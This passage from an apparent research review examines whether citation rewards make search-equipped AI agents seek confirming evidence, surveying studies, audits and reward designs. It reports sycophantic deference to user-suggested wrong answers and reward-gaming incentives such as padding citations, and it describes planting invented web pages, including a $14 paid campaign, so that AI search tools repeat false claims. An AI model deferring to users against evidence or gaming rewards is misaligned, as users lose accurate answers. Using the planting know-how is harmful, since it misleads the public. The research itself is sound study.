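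One of DR Tulu's answers that met this criterion was to a question about how a particular variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease. The answer cites two snippets with different identifiers for the claim that variants of this gene are linked to three neurological disorders. In the list of sources, both snippets are titled "Clinical and genetic characterization of CACNA1A-related", except that one title ends with the word "disease". The snippets appear to come from the same article, returned by two different searches. DR Tulu's citation reward would count both identifiers as valid.

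## Do models look for confirming text, and is the reward the cause?

Confirmation bias is a tendency to look for evidence that agrees with an existing belief, or to give that evidence too much weight. An agent could show it by using only a claim's own wording in its searches, or by choosing an answer first and then finding a page to cite for it. Two studies from 2026 tested language models for this bias, one with a search tool and the other with a number puzzle. Neither trained a model on a citation reward, so they can show whether the bias exists but not whether such a reward causes it.

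### A wrong answer planted before the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked models about invented people and events so that the models could not answer from memory. One question was who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three short documents, written as firsthand records from the time, supported the correct author. Three later records credited someone else, and the remaining documents were unrelated. Although each side had three documents, a careful reader had a reason to prefer the firsthand records.

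Each agent could make eight tool calls. One tool searched and returned up to three documents with short snippets, and a second opened one document in full. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user also suggested a wrong answer ("I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure") and then asked the agent to check. Each model received the same 200 questions in both conditions.

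The table gives the fall, in percentage points, when the user made the wrong suggestion. An opposing document is one that supports the correct answer. Small negative numbers are improvements that could be due to chance.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs in which a search returned an opposing document | Runs in which the agent opened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
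| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The models failed at different stages. Luna's searches returned an opposing document in 76% of runs when the user suggested nobody, but in only 20.5% when the user suggested a candidate. With a suggestion, Qwen3-Next usually still found an opposing document but opened one in only 25.5% of runs, down from 58%. MiniMax opened one in most runs with a suggestion, but in 45% of those it still wrongly named the user's candidate, compared with 23% when the user suggested nobody.

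Luna's queries explain much of its result. The share of its queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and the share returning mostly documents for that candidate rose from 40% to 84%. Luna's behavior resembles that of an agent that searches for "S shortens colds" and never comes across passage C, the larger trial that found no effect.

But Xiao and Yu point out that the search tool ranked documents by keywords, and the two sides' documents used different vocabulary. Any query containing Corvane's name would therefore favour documents about Corvane, even if the agent was searching for the name to check it, as the user had asked. The result could also reflect trust in the user, or sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). Relying on the user sometimes helped, since correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points.

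In another condition, the agents stated their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by −6 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's improvement was statistically clear. This fits the idea that the user's involvement matters. However, a model has little basis for a specific wrong guess about an invented world, so its own hypothesis may have been too vague to mislead it.

### When reading the other side does not help

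Xiao and Yu also told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. With the wrong suggestion still in place, the share of runs in which Luna opened opposing documents rose by 34 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 30 points. Sol and Qwen3-Next also improved on both measures. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points in accuracy although it opened opposing documents only slightly more often. It had already been opening them in most runs, so the instruction may have changed how it used the documents it opened.

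The share of runs in which MiniMax opened opposing documents rose by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A different instruction, which told the agent to open a source for each candidate it had seen, lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points. That instruction also helped Luna and Sol less than the first one did, perhaps because an agent can follow it without looking for candidates that its searches have missed.

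Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory, but MiniMax's result is a reason not to measure how well an agent tests a claim by counting the opposing pages it opens. An agent could read passage C and still conclude that S works.

### Confirming tests in a number puzzle

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to people in 1960. A player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find out what it is. In Wason's study, the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Suppose the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Testing 8, 10, 12 will get a "yes", but the guess could still be right or wrong. Testing 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, will also get a "yes", which shows that the guess is wrong.

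The models played with other rules and starting triples. At each turn, a model stated its current guess and then proposed a triple. Another language model turned the guess into a short computer program, which checked whether the triple fitted the guess. A triple that fitted counted as compatible, or confirming, and one that did not counted as incompatible, or falsifying. The measure of bias was:

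I:C ratio = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

A ratio below 1 means the model ran more confirming tests than falsifying ones. All eleven entries in the comparison were below 1, ranging from 0.14 to 0.72. They covered eight models, three of which played both with and without writing out their reasoning first. The models found between 6% and 73% of the rules, and those with higher ratios generally found more. But the ratio does not fully explain success, because when Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

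The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under "think in opposites", the player chooses a property of the last triple and tests a triple with the opposite property. Under "dual goal", the player looks for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that do not. Jhaveri and colleagues report that average success rose from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six entries in which the model wrote out its reasoning. The other five, averaged the same way, scored 19% with no instruction, 25% with "think in opposites" and 13% with "dual goal".

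They also tried to teach models this habit through training. They had Qwen3 models play with the "think in opposites" instruction, then trained models to imitate the resulting tests without seeing the instruction. A model trained on its own tests solved about as many puzzles as it had with the instruction. The trained models also improved on a different puzzle, in which a player works out which objects switch on a machine, though the instruction itself helped more.

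Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. With up to five more attempts at problems it got wrong, the trained eight-billion-parameter model solved 60% of one problem set, compared with 33% for the untrained version. The larger model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

This task involves no citations, documents or web searches, and the training used imitation rather than a reward. Still, the study shows that training can change how often a model looks for counterexamples, and that the change can carry over to other tasks. A reward that favoured confirming tests might therefore make a model look for counterexamples less often across many tasks, but the study did not test that.

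A search for confirming evidence may also turn up contrary evidence more often on the web than in the puzzle. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test compatible with a guess can disprove it when the true rule is narrower than the guess, but they mostly used broad rules, which makes this less common. On the web, a paper that disputes a claim usually mentions it, so a one-sided query such as "S shortens colds" could also return evidence against the claim, such as passage C.

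### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues ran an earlier version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, which copies words from an answer into another document. Their model, Command R+, first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with citations. When the copied phrase reappeared in the new version, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was random.

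Khan and Bhuyan found another possible explanation for the 55% figure. A model may cite a document again because it still supports the other statement. In their own test, between 79% and 90% of such documents kept a citation somewhere in the answer after the change, compared with 100% when the researchers changed nothing. The high rate was therefore not evidence that the copied phrase had attracted the citation. This objection applies less to the 57% figure because the model had not previously cited those documents.

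van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as it answered short factual questions. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", one run included a document that gave the answer and another an irrelevant document. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other and measured whether it became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

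The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. Changing the model's activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, while activity at the answer mattered less. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected answer accuracy. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model, though larger models may work differently.

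A model can cite passages by matching names without preferring those that agree with its claim. Passage C also mentions S and colds, so such a model might cite C for the claim it contradicts. A support check would usually penalise that mistake, so training on citation rewards could make it less common even if the training also encouraged one-sided searching.

### The causal argument

The argument that a citation reward produces confirmation bias has four links:

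| Link | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The reward pays for support and pays nothing extra for finding evidence against the claim. | True of most of the scoring formulas, although an agent can earn credit by reporting the opposing evidence in a sentence of its own. |
| The agent settles on a claim before it has finished searching. | Partly tested. Models sometimes cite as if the answer came first, but these tests gave them fixed passages. |
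| Searching for the claim's own words is the cheapest way to find support. | Partly tested, with a keyword search tool and invented documents. |
| Training makes such searches more common. | Not tested by these studies. |

The second link matters most, as an illustration with DR Tulu's citation reward shows. Suppose an agent has already decided to write that S shortens colds. A search in the claim's own words finds a supporting snippet 90% of the time, and a search for trials with no effect does so 40% of the time. The agent earns 1 if the cited snippet fully supports the claim and 0.4 if it is relevant but gives no support. The expected rewards are:

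search for the claim: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94

search for trials with no effect: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

Reinforcement learning would tend to make the first search more common. But suppose the agent writes its claim after searching, to match what it finds. If it finds passage C, it can write that a larger trial found no effect and earn a reward of 1. When both searches are equally likely to return something usable, they have the same expected reward, so the citation reward doesn't favor either.

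A citation reward can therefore encourage an agent to look for sources that support its claims or to adjust its claims to fit its sources. Huang and colleagues' model, which could not search, raised its score largely by leaving out unsupported sentences. A search agent can do either, and which it learns probably depends on how readily it changes its first answer and how much effort a new search takes.

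The closest evidence on the fourth link is indirect. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward for one copy of their agent, DR Tulu, but they compared benchmark scores, not the direction of its searches. Khan and Bhuyan tested trained search agents, but none had learned from a citation reward.

### Other possible causes

The best-supported alternative explanation is that models defer to the user. Xiao and Yu tested nine models with and without the user suggesting a wrong answer, changing nothing else, and six were much less accurate with the suggestion. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that wording can affect accuracy even without a search. They compared versions of the same question, such as asking what evidence supports or what evidence challenges the view that the flavouring MSG is harmful in small doses. A citation reward could add to this effect,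 but models can show it without searching or citing anything.

The order of search results can also bias a model's answer. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu kept the same three documents on the first page of results and swapped the order of the two that gave conflicting answers. Putting the wrong answer first made nine of ten models clearly more likely to adopt it, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received all the relevant documents in full, order had a clear effect on only one of them. An agent that searches without preference could still give a one-sided answer if the search engine ranks confirming pages first.

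Rewarding only the final answer might encourage an agent to guess early and then look for confirmation. Khan and Bhuyan tested agents trained mainly in this way and found that they generally followed planted words about as often as the model they came from. The one clear difference was that R-Search followed planted words three percentage points more often on web-based questions. The researchers had switched off the agents' own searching, so the training could still have affected which evidence the agents would look for.

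Some agents may miss opposing evidence because they stop too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) models research as a search that ends within a fixed budget, and distinguishes the records that exist from the refutations an agent finds before answering. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied several agent systems on difficult search questions. The systems failed on more than half, mostly because they ran out of tool calls or room for text, or stopped early. This alone cannot explain Luna's result, because Luna had eight tool calls with or without the user's suggestion. A tight limit could still make a one-sided start harder to correct.

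More search steps may not help if they all pursue the same idea. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) argues that an agent that follows a single line of search can grow more confident in a wrong first idea, and proposes separate searches for competing hypotheses. In *DeepRewind* (2026), researchers started a GPT-4o agent from the least plausible of five beliefs. New evidence later invalidated 46.4% of the conclusions the agent accepted along the way. A control system that could block or undo such conclusions cut that share by 26.2 percentage points with the same model, so an agent's design matters as well as its training.

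Finally, the model may have had the habit before anyone trained it to search. The puzzle results suggest this, as does the post-rationalization that Khan and Bhuyan found in the model their agents came from. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model is most likely to give the same answer with and without written reasoning when it already strongly favours one answer. These studies do not show that the habits come from pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, because most of the models had also been trained to follow instructions and the studies do not separate the effects of the two stages.

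On this evidence, confirmation bias can appear without a citation reward, and user suggestions and existing habits are better supported as causes. The reward could still make the bias worse. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no clear loss, so not all search agents share the weakness. But Xiao and Yu compared finished models without varying their training, so their results cannot explain the difference.

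### An experiment that could separate the causes

A direct test would compare four copies of one model. Three would train on the same questions with the same search tool, and the fourth would stay untrained. Of the three, one would be rewarded only for a correct final answer, and another would also receive a citation reward. The third would imitate good research sessions without reinforcement learning, a comparison that Khan and Bhuyan call the most valuable addition to their own study. The rewards for the first two would have to differ from the first training step, unlike in the DR Tulu comparison. The training searches would also need to include opposing sources, or the copies could not learn to avoid them.

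The researchers would then test every copy on new questions with planted evidence: an original source, an independent one that agrees with it, a rewrite and an opposing source. They would record the queries, the pages that appeared, the pages the agent opened, the sources it cited and its answer. To separate the causes, they would also vary the user's suggestion, the search tool and the number of tool calls. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

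| Main cause | When agents should miss opposing sources |
|---|---|
| Citation reward | More often after training with the citation reward than without it, with a gap that grows during training |
| Deference to the user | Mainly when the user suggests an answer, in every copy |
| Keyword matching | Less often when the search tool returns a balanced set of pages whatever the wording |
| Reward for the final answer | More often in both reward-trained copies than in the other two |
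| Too few search steps | Less often when the agent can make more tool calls |
| Earlier habits | About equally often in every copy, including the untrained one |

Several causes could act together. For example, if the citation reward makes an agent more deferential, the gap between the two reward-trained copies might appear only when the user suggests an answer. The researchers would therefore need to test the conditions in combination.

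The test would also have to be large. With 200 questions, Xiao and Yu could estimate Luna's loss of accuracy to within about eight percentage points. The difference between two such losses, treated as independent, would be uncertain by about 12 points, or about six with 800 questions. Reinforcement learning can also produce different results each time, so the researchers would need to train each version more than once before attributing a difference to the reward.

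## How well sourced and how balanced are the answers people get?

Outsiders can't run an experiment like that on commercial assistants because they don't control how the models are trained, so they audit the answers instead.

In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, and 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful often had worse citations, partly because systems that copied closely from web pages cited accurately but gave less useful answers.

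### How DeepTRACE audits an answer

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a broader audit, with measures based on complaints from a usability study, *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024). For each answer, a script collects the text, citations and list of sources. A language model then splits the text into statements and marks those relevant to the question.

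The program builds two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. The citation table has a tick wherever a statement cites a source. For the support table, a judge model reads the full text of each source and ticks every statement that the source supports, whether or not the statement cites it. Citation accuracy is the share of ticks in the citation table that also appear in the support table. In the paper's worked example, the answer makes seven citations and four also appear in the support table, so its accuracy is 4/7.

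Experts contributed 135 of the 303 test questions. The other 168 are debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" For these, the judge also sorts the answer's statements into those that agree with the question's slant, those that disagree and those that are neutral. An answer is one-sided unless it includes both statements that agree and statements that disagree. A one-sided answer is overconfident if its tone gets the highest of five confidence ratings.

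The results below date from 27 August 2025. The last two columns cover both kinds of question.

| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
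| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

Every system gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. Perplexity's ordinary search mode did so for over 83%, usually in a very confident tone. But the questions were worded as requests for one side, so some of these answers were what the user requested. For example, GPT-5's deep research mode mostly argued for banning bottled water when asked why we should, and mostly argued against a ban when asked why we should not.

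Long answers also pass this measure more easily, because a single opposing statement is enough. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements and Gemini's 24, which may explain some of the difference between them.

The figures for support need more caution. In a check of 100 cases, the judge's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62. Some averages are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research mode made about six citations per answer, and an accuracy of 58% implies that three or four were accurate. But each answer had only about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of those lacked support, the accurate citations had almost nothing to support. Copilot's figures have the same problem. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

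### Do its measures favour a second source?

Two of DeepTRACE's measures deal with redundant sources:

- **Source necessity** is the share of listed sources that an answer needs for all its supported statements to keep their support.
- **Citation thoroughness** is the share of ticks in the support table that also appear in the citation table. An answer loses marks if it lists a source that supports a statement but does not cite it there.

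The table applies these definitions to the passages about supplement S (B2 is the rewrite of A, and C is the larger, opposing trial).

| Answer | Sources listed | Sources cited | Source necessity | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S shortens colds. | A | A | 1 | 1 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B | A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B | A and B | 1/2 | 1 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B2 | A and B2 | 1/2 | 1 |
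| One trial found that S shortens colds. A larger trial found no effect. | A and C | A for the first sentence, C for the second | 1 | 1 |

The two measures partly conflict. Listing B lowers necessity, but once B is listed, citing it keeps thoroughness from falling without lowering necessity further. An answer that makes the flat claim can get full marks on both measures only by leaving B out. Finding B earns an agent no credit for thoroughness, because that measure counts only the sources the answer lists. Neither measure distinguishes B from B2.

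The conflict comes from the usability study, which led to recommendations both to cite all relevant sources for a claim and to present only necessary ones. The paper assigns both recommendations to the source necessity measure, although that measure penalises citing all relevant sources. A system can still score high on both measures when different sources support different statements, and GPT-5's deep research mode scored 87.5% on each.

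The published necessity scores also may not match the definition. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe the calculation as a minimum vertex cover, a standard network problem whose solution can include statements as well as sources. When sources A and B share one statement, the solution is the statement itself.

DeepTRACE gives clearer credit for passage C because, on a debate question, reporting the larger trial would keep the answer from counting as one-sided. But the audit does not check whether an answer is right, so a balanced answer could give a weak objection as much space as a strong one.

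### What users reward

Companies can also learn from what users prefer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Users asked their own questions, saw answers from two of 13 anonymous search-equipped models, and chose the better one. The researchers estimated how features of an answer related to its chance of winning, using the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model.

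Answers with more citations tended to win, as did longer ones. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equal, an increase of one standardised unit (not one citation) in either feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no statistically clear effect.

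These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have been better in ways the analysis missed. The votes were not random, since experts agreed with users on 68% of a sample of 100 when neither chose a tie. But users apparently did little to check the links. WebGPT's contractors, by contrast, had to read the references before they voted.

A reward model trained on these votes would probably reward the presence of citations more than their content. For "S shortens colds", it might raise an answer's score for adding B, the rewrite B2 or an unrelated page about vitamins, and deduct little or nothing for citing C as support for the claim, even though C contradicts it. A model trained on that reward would learn to add links. Combining the votes with a support check, as Miroyan and colleagues suggest for future scoring, would remove the incentive to cite the vitamin page but not the incentive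 to cite B2.

### When one planted page is enough

A citation can be accurate and still lead to a false claim if someone has written a page for that purpose. BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this in February 2026. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, his report as reprinted by SoylentNews, describes how he spent 20 minutes on an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". The article ranked him first, based on a championship that doesn't exist. He published it on his personal website, which doesn't get much traffic, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

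ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools repeated the claim within 24 hours and cited the article as evidence, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*.

Google replied that its search ranking keeps results "99% spam-free" and that it was working to address attempts to game its systems. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt and expose covert efforts to influence its tools. Both said they warn users about mistakes. Google later made manipulating AI answers a violation of its spam policy, but researchers could still plant other invented facts, as Channel 24 reported in *AI-чатботи легко обманути* in May 2026.

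Germain's test covered one frivolous topic. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, October 2026) covered 56 topics, all invented to be data voids, meaning topics on which the web has little or no reliable information. The researchers published one page on each. One page claimed that small aircraft are always red and cited a made-up "AeroColor Safety Study". They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. One question was why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red.

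The planted page appeared in 31% of the tests, nearly always with its content and a link. The share was 42.3% when the page was on an established website or the researchers had submitted it to Google. These figures include answers that cited the page to question it, but only 26.8% of the content that the assistants cited or used came with a warning. In roughly 22% of all tests, the assistant therefore gave the user planted content without a warning. Asking a sceptical question helped only slightly.

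Guerra and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite ordinary web pages that had correct technical terms, statistics and references to other sources. These are usually signs of a careful source, but anyone can add them to an invented page, and the researchers included all three in most of the pages they invented.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search services in March and April 2026 by publishing articles about an invented concept on nine websites that accept posts from the public. Eight of the services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok, cited at least one article within a week. A check of whether a source supports a claim would accept these planted pages. Requiring several supporting pages might not help much, because all nine came from one team, and a reward that adds up supporting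 citations could count each of them.

Apparent corroboration of this kind can be bought cheaply. The researchers paid a marketing firm $14 and got 13 posts about a made-up research topic, and one AI search service cited the firm's work within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such marketing succeeds. But many of the sources that assistants rely on are open to the same method, since between six and ten of the ten websites that each AI service cited most let ordinary users publish.

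### When other sources exist

AI services cite planted pages and repeat their details less often when other pages cover the same topic. Once a service had started citing the articles about the invented concept, 62.9% of its answers cited one and 32.2% repeated a distinctive detail. For a topic that was already widely discussed, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. Liu and colleagues tested only one topic of each kind, and different services cited the articles on each topic, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

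An audit from August 2026 fits this pattern. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Assistants can usually find published corrections of well-known propaganda, unlike corrections of a claim that someone invented last week.

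But a published correction doesn't always help. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

Chatbots also still send some shoppers to risky websites, such as imitations of real shops. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky websites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. The problem was worst for smaller brands, probably because they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

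### Why audits cannot identify the reward

Companies have mostly not published the rewards they use to train these assistants. A one-sided answer about bottled water could come from a citation reward, but also from deference to the user, the ranking of search results, the company's instructions to the model or training on user votes. GPT-5's citations were accurate 79.1% of the time in deep research mode and 31.4% in web search mode. The two modes may differ in their training, their instructions and how much they search, and the audit cannot separate the effects of these differences.

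The planted pages are even weaker evidence of confirmation bias. The researchers chose topics nobody else had written about, so an assistant had no opposing page to find or ignore. It judged its source poorly by not warning that the claim rested on a single unknown website, but an assistant that had never received a citation reward might well have done the same.

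## How could a reward pay for testing a claim?

A reward for support can give full marks to an answer that cites one favourable page, so a developer who wants a model to test its claims has to score something else. Researchers have proposed rewarding an opponent for finding contrary evidence, grading how an answer handles disagreement, and writing criteria from evidence gathered in advance. A developer could also count independent sources or reward accurate confidence. These schemes could give an agent a reason to look for passage C, the larger trial that found no effect of supplement S, or passage B, the separate trial that agrees with passage A. But an agent could also earn part of each reward without searching for either passage.

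### An opponent that searches for contrary evidence

The WebGPT and GopherCite teams both suggested adding an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving and colleagues, 2018) describes the general method, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge gives the reward to the winner. The reward therefore encourages each system to expose the other's mistakes, which may help the judge settle questions that nobody could easily answer alone.

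For citations, one agent would defend "S shortens colds" and another would attack it. If the defender cites A, the opponent can gain by finding C. If the defender adds B2, the news rewrite of A, the opponent can gain by showing that it came from A. The defender's best replies are to find B or retreat to a weaker claim, such as "one trial found that S shortens colds". Rewarding the winner could therefore encourage the agents to search for both opposing and independent sources, without a separate formula for either.

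However, it rewards whatever persuades the judge. Even if S did work, the opponent could win by citing a small, badly run trial and making it sound important. Two copies of the same model may also share blind spots, and if neither finds C, the claim will go unchallenged.

The honest side may also have the harder job, because a false claim can take much longer to refute than to make. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory let the honest debater use an exponential number of computing steps. They designed debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly as problems get larger. Their result is mathematical, so it doesn't show how well people would judge a debate about medical trials. The 2018 paper's only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits,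 and debate in ordinary language was still a proposal.

*Argus* (2026) takes a related approach without an opponent. An agent checks the evidence it has collected and writes an answer. Training also has it write a "shadow" answer from the evidence it had before checking. The reward depends on the contrast between the two answers, so a check that contributed nothing isn't rewarded just because the final answer was right. If a developer rewarded only the improvement, the model could increase its reward by making the shadow answer worse.

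### One agent for each document

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested a form of debate on written sources. Their system, MADAM-RAG, assigns each retrieved document to a separate agent, with all the agents running on the same language model:

1. Each agent answers the question using only its own document.
2. An aggregator compares these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
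3. The agents read the combined answer and keep or revise their own.
4. The process repeats until no agent changes its answer, up to a maximum of three rounds.

In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third wrongly gives 1998. A good answer includes the first two dates and leaves out the third.

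Wang and colleagues compared this system with the usual method of giving a model all the documents at once. The table shows accuracy on two test sets. Each FaithEval question has one right answer and comes with some documents that contain planted errors. RAMDocs, which the researchers built, mixes planted errors with ambiguous names and irrelevant documents. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong ones.

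| Model | FaithEval, all at once | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, all at once | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains were large when planted errors were the only problem, but much smaller on the mixed set. Debate produced only part of the gains. With Llama, three rounds instead of one raised accuracy on FaithEval by 5.3 points, from 37.8% to 43.1%. The other 10.5 points of improvement came from reading the documents separately and then comparing the answers.

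Giving each document its own agent helps a source in the minority, such as C. In one test, one right answer had a single supporting document while another had up to three. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell by up to 8% with the usual method and by less with MADAM-RAG. But a copy gets an agent too, so A and B2 would have two agents against C's one. When the researchers went from one to three documents promoting a false answer, every method became less accurate, although MADAM-RAG remained the best.

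MADAM-RAG is a method for answering questions, not a training reward. Its agents don't search, so none of them would look for C. If a developer rewarded each agent for winning, an agent with a false document would learn to defend it. The method also takes a lot of compute, since six documents and three rounds can require 21 model calls instead of one.

### Scoring how an answer handles disagreement

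A good response to disagreement between sources depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 458 questions by how their search results differ and defines the expected answer for each type of difference.

| Type | Example | Expected answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer, without doubts or alternative views | 161 |
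| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | A combination of the partial answers, not presented as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the disagreement | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | The most recent figure, with older ones optional | 62 |
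| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The correct date, ignoring the unreliable source | 5 |

With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode wrote answers whose sources supported 96.2% of the factual sentences. But only 68.3% of its answers handled the sources as expected. For conflicting opinions or research, the category that fits A and C, the figure was 36.2%. Many of the failed answers gave only one view, or gave several with a strong bias towards one. A citation reward would have done little to correct these answers.

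The model did much better on these questions when it first had to identify the type of conflict: 73.3% of its answers met the standard. When the researchers told it the correct type, 87.9% did. So it could write a balanced answer, but it often failed to recognise that the question called for one. Even the best model the researchers tested identified the correct type for only 65.3% of all questions.

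A developer could use the same check as a reward. The judge model agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 examples, but it saw only the question, the type of conflict and the answer, not the sources. A model could satisfy such a judge by inventing a disagreement or choosing a trivial one, so the developer would also need a separate check that the sources support the answer. A neutral tone doesn't guarantee a sensible conclusion. An answer could give A and C equal space without mentioning that C was the larger trial. The earlier experiments with planted answers also showed that an agent can read opposing evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

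*ConflictRAG* (2026) combines several such measures into one score, giving 35% of the weight to correct answers, 25% to detecting conflicts, 25% to resolving them appropriately, and 15% to faithfulness to the sources. The researchers intend the score only as a diagnostic tool and acknowledge that it favours systems with a component for handling conflicts. Used as a reward, it would similarly favour answers that visibly discuss disagreement.

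### A reward for independence and conflict together

Zhao and colleagues went further and trained a model with a reward that covers both independence and conflict. Their judge examines the question, the retrieved documents and the cited answer in up to six steps, and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have at least two independent evidence roots?
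4. If the sources disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer combine agreeing sources without overstating the claim, or attribute a disagreement to the sources involved?
6. If there is a disagreement, does the answer weigh the sources sensibly, considering their authority, date and consistency?

The number of the failed step becomes the label, and an answer that passes every applicable step gets a 7. The reward is then:

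reward = (label − 1) / 6

The table applies these steps to supplement S, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Documents retrieved | Answer | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cites A for the claim | 2 | 0.17 |
| A and B2 | Cites both for the claim | 3 | 0.33 |
| A and B | Cites both, without overstating the claim | 7 | 1 |
| A, B and C | Cites A and B, ignores C | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | Reports all three and weighs them sensibly | 7 | 1 |

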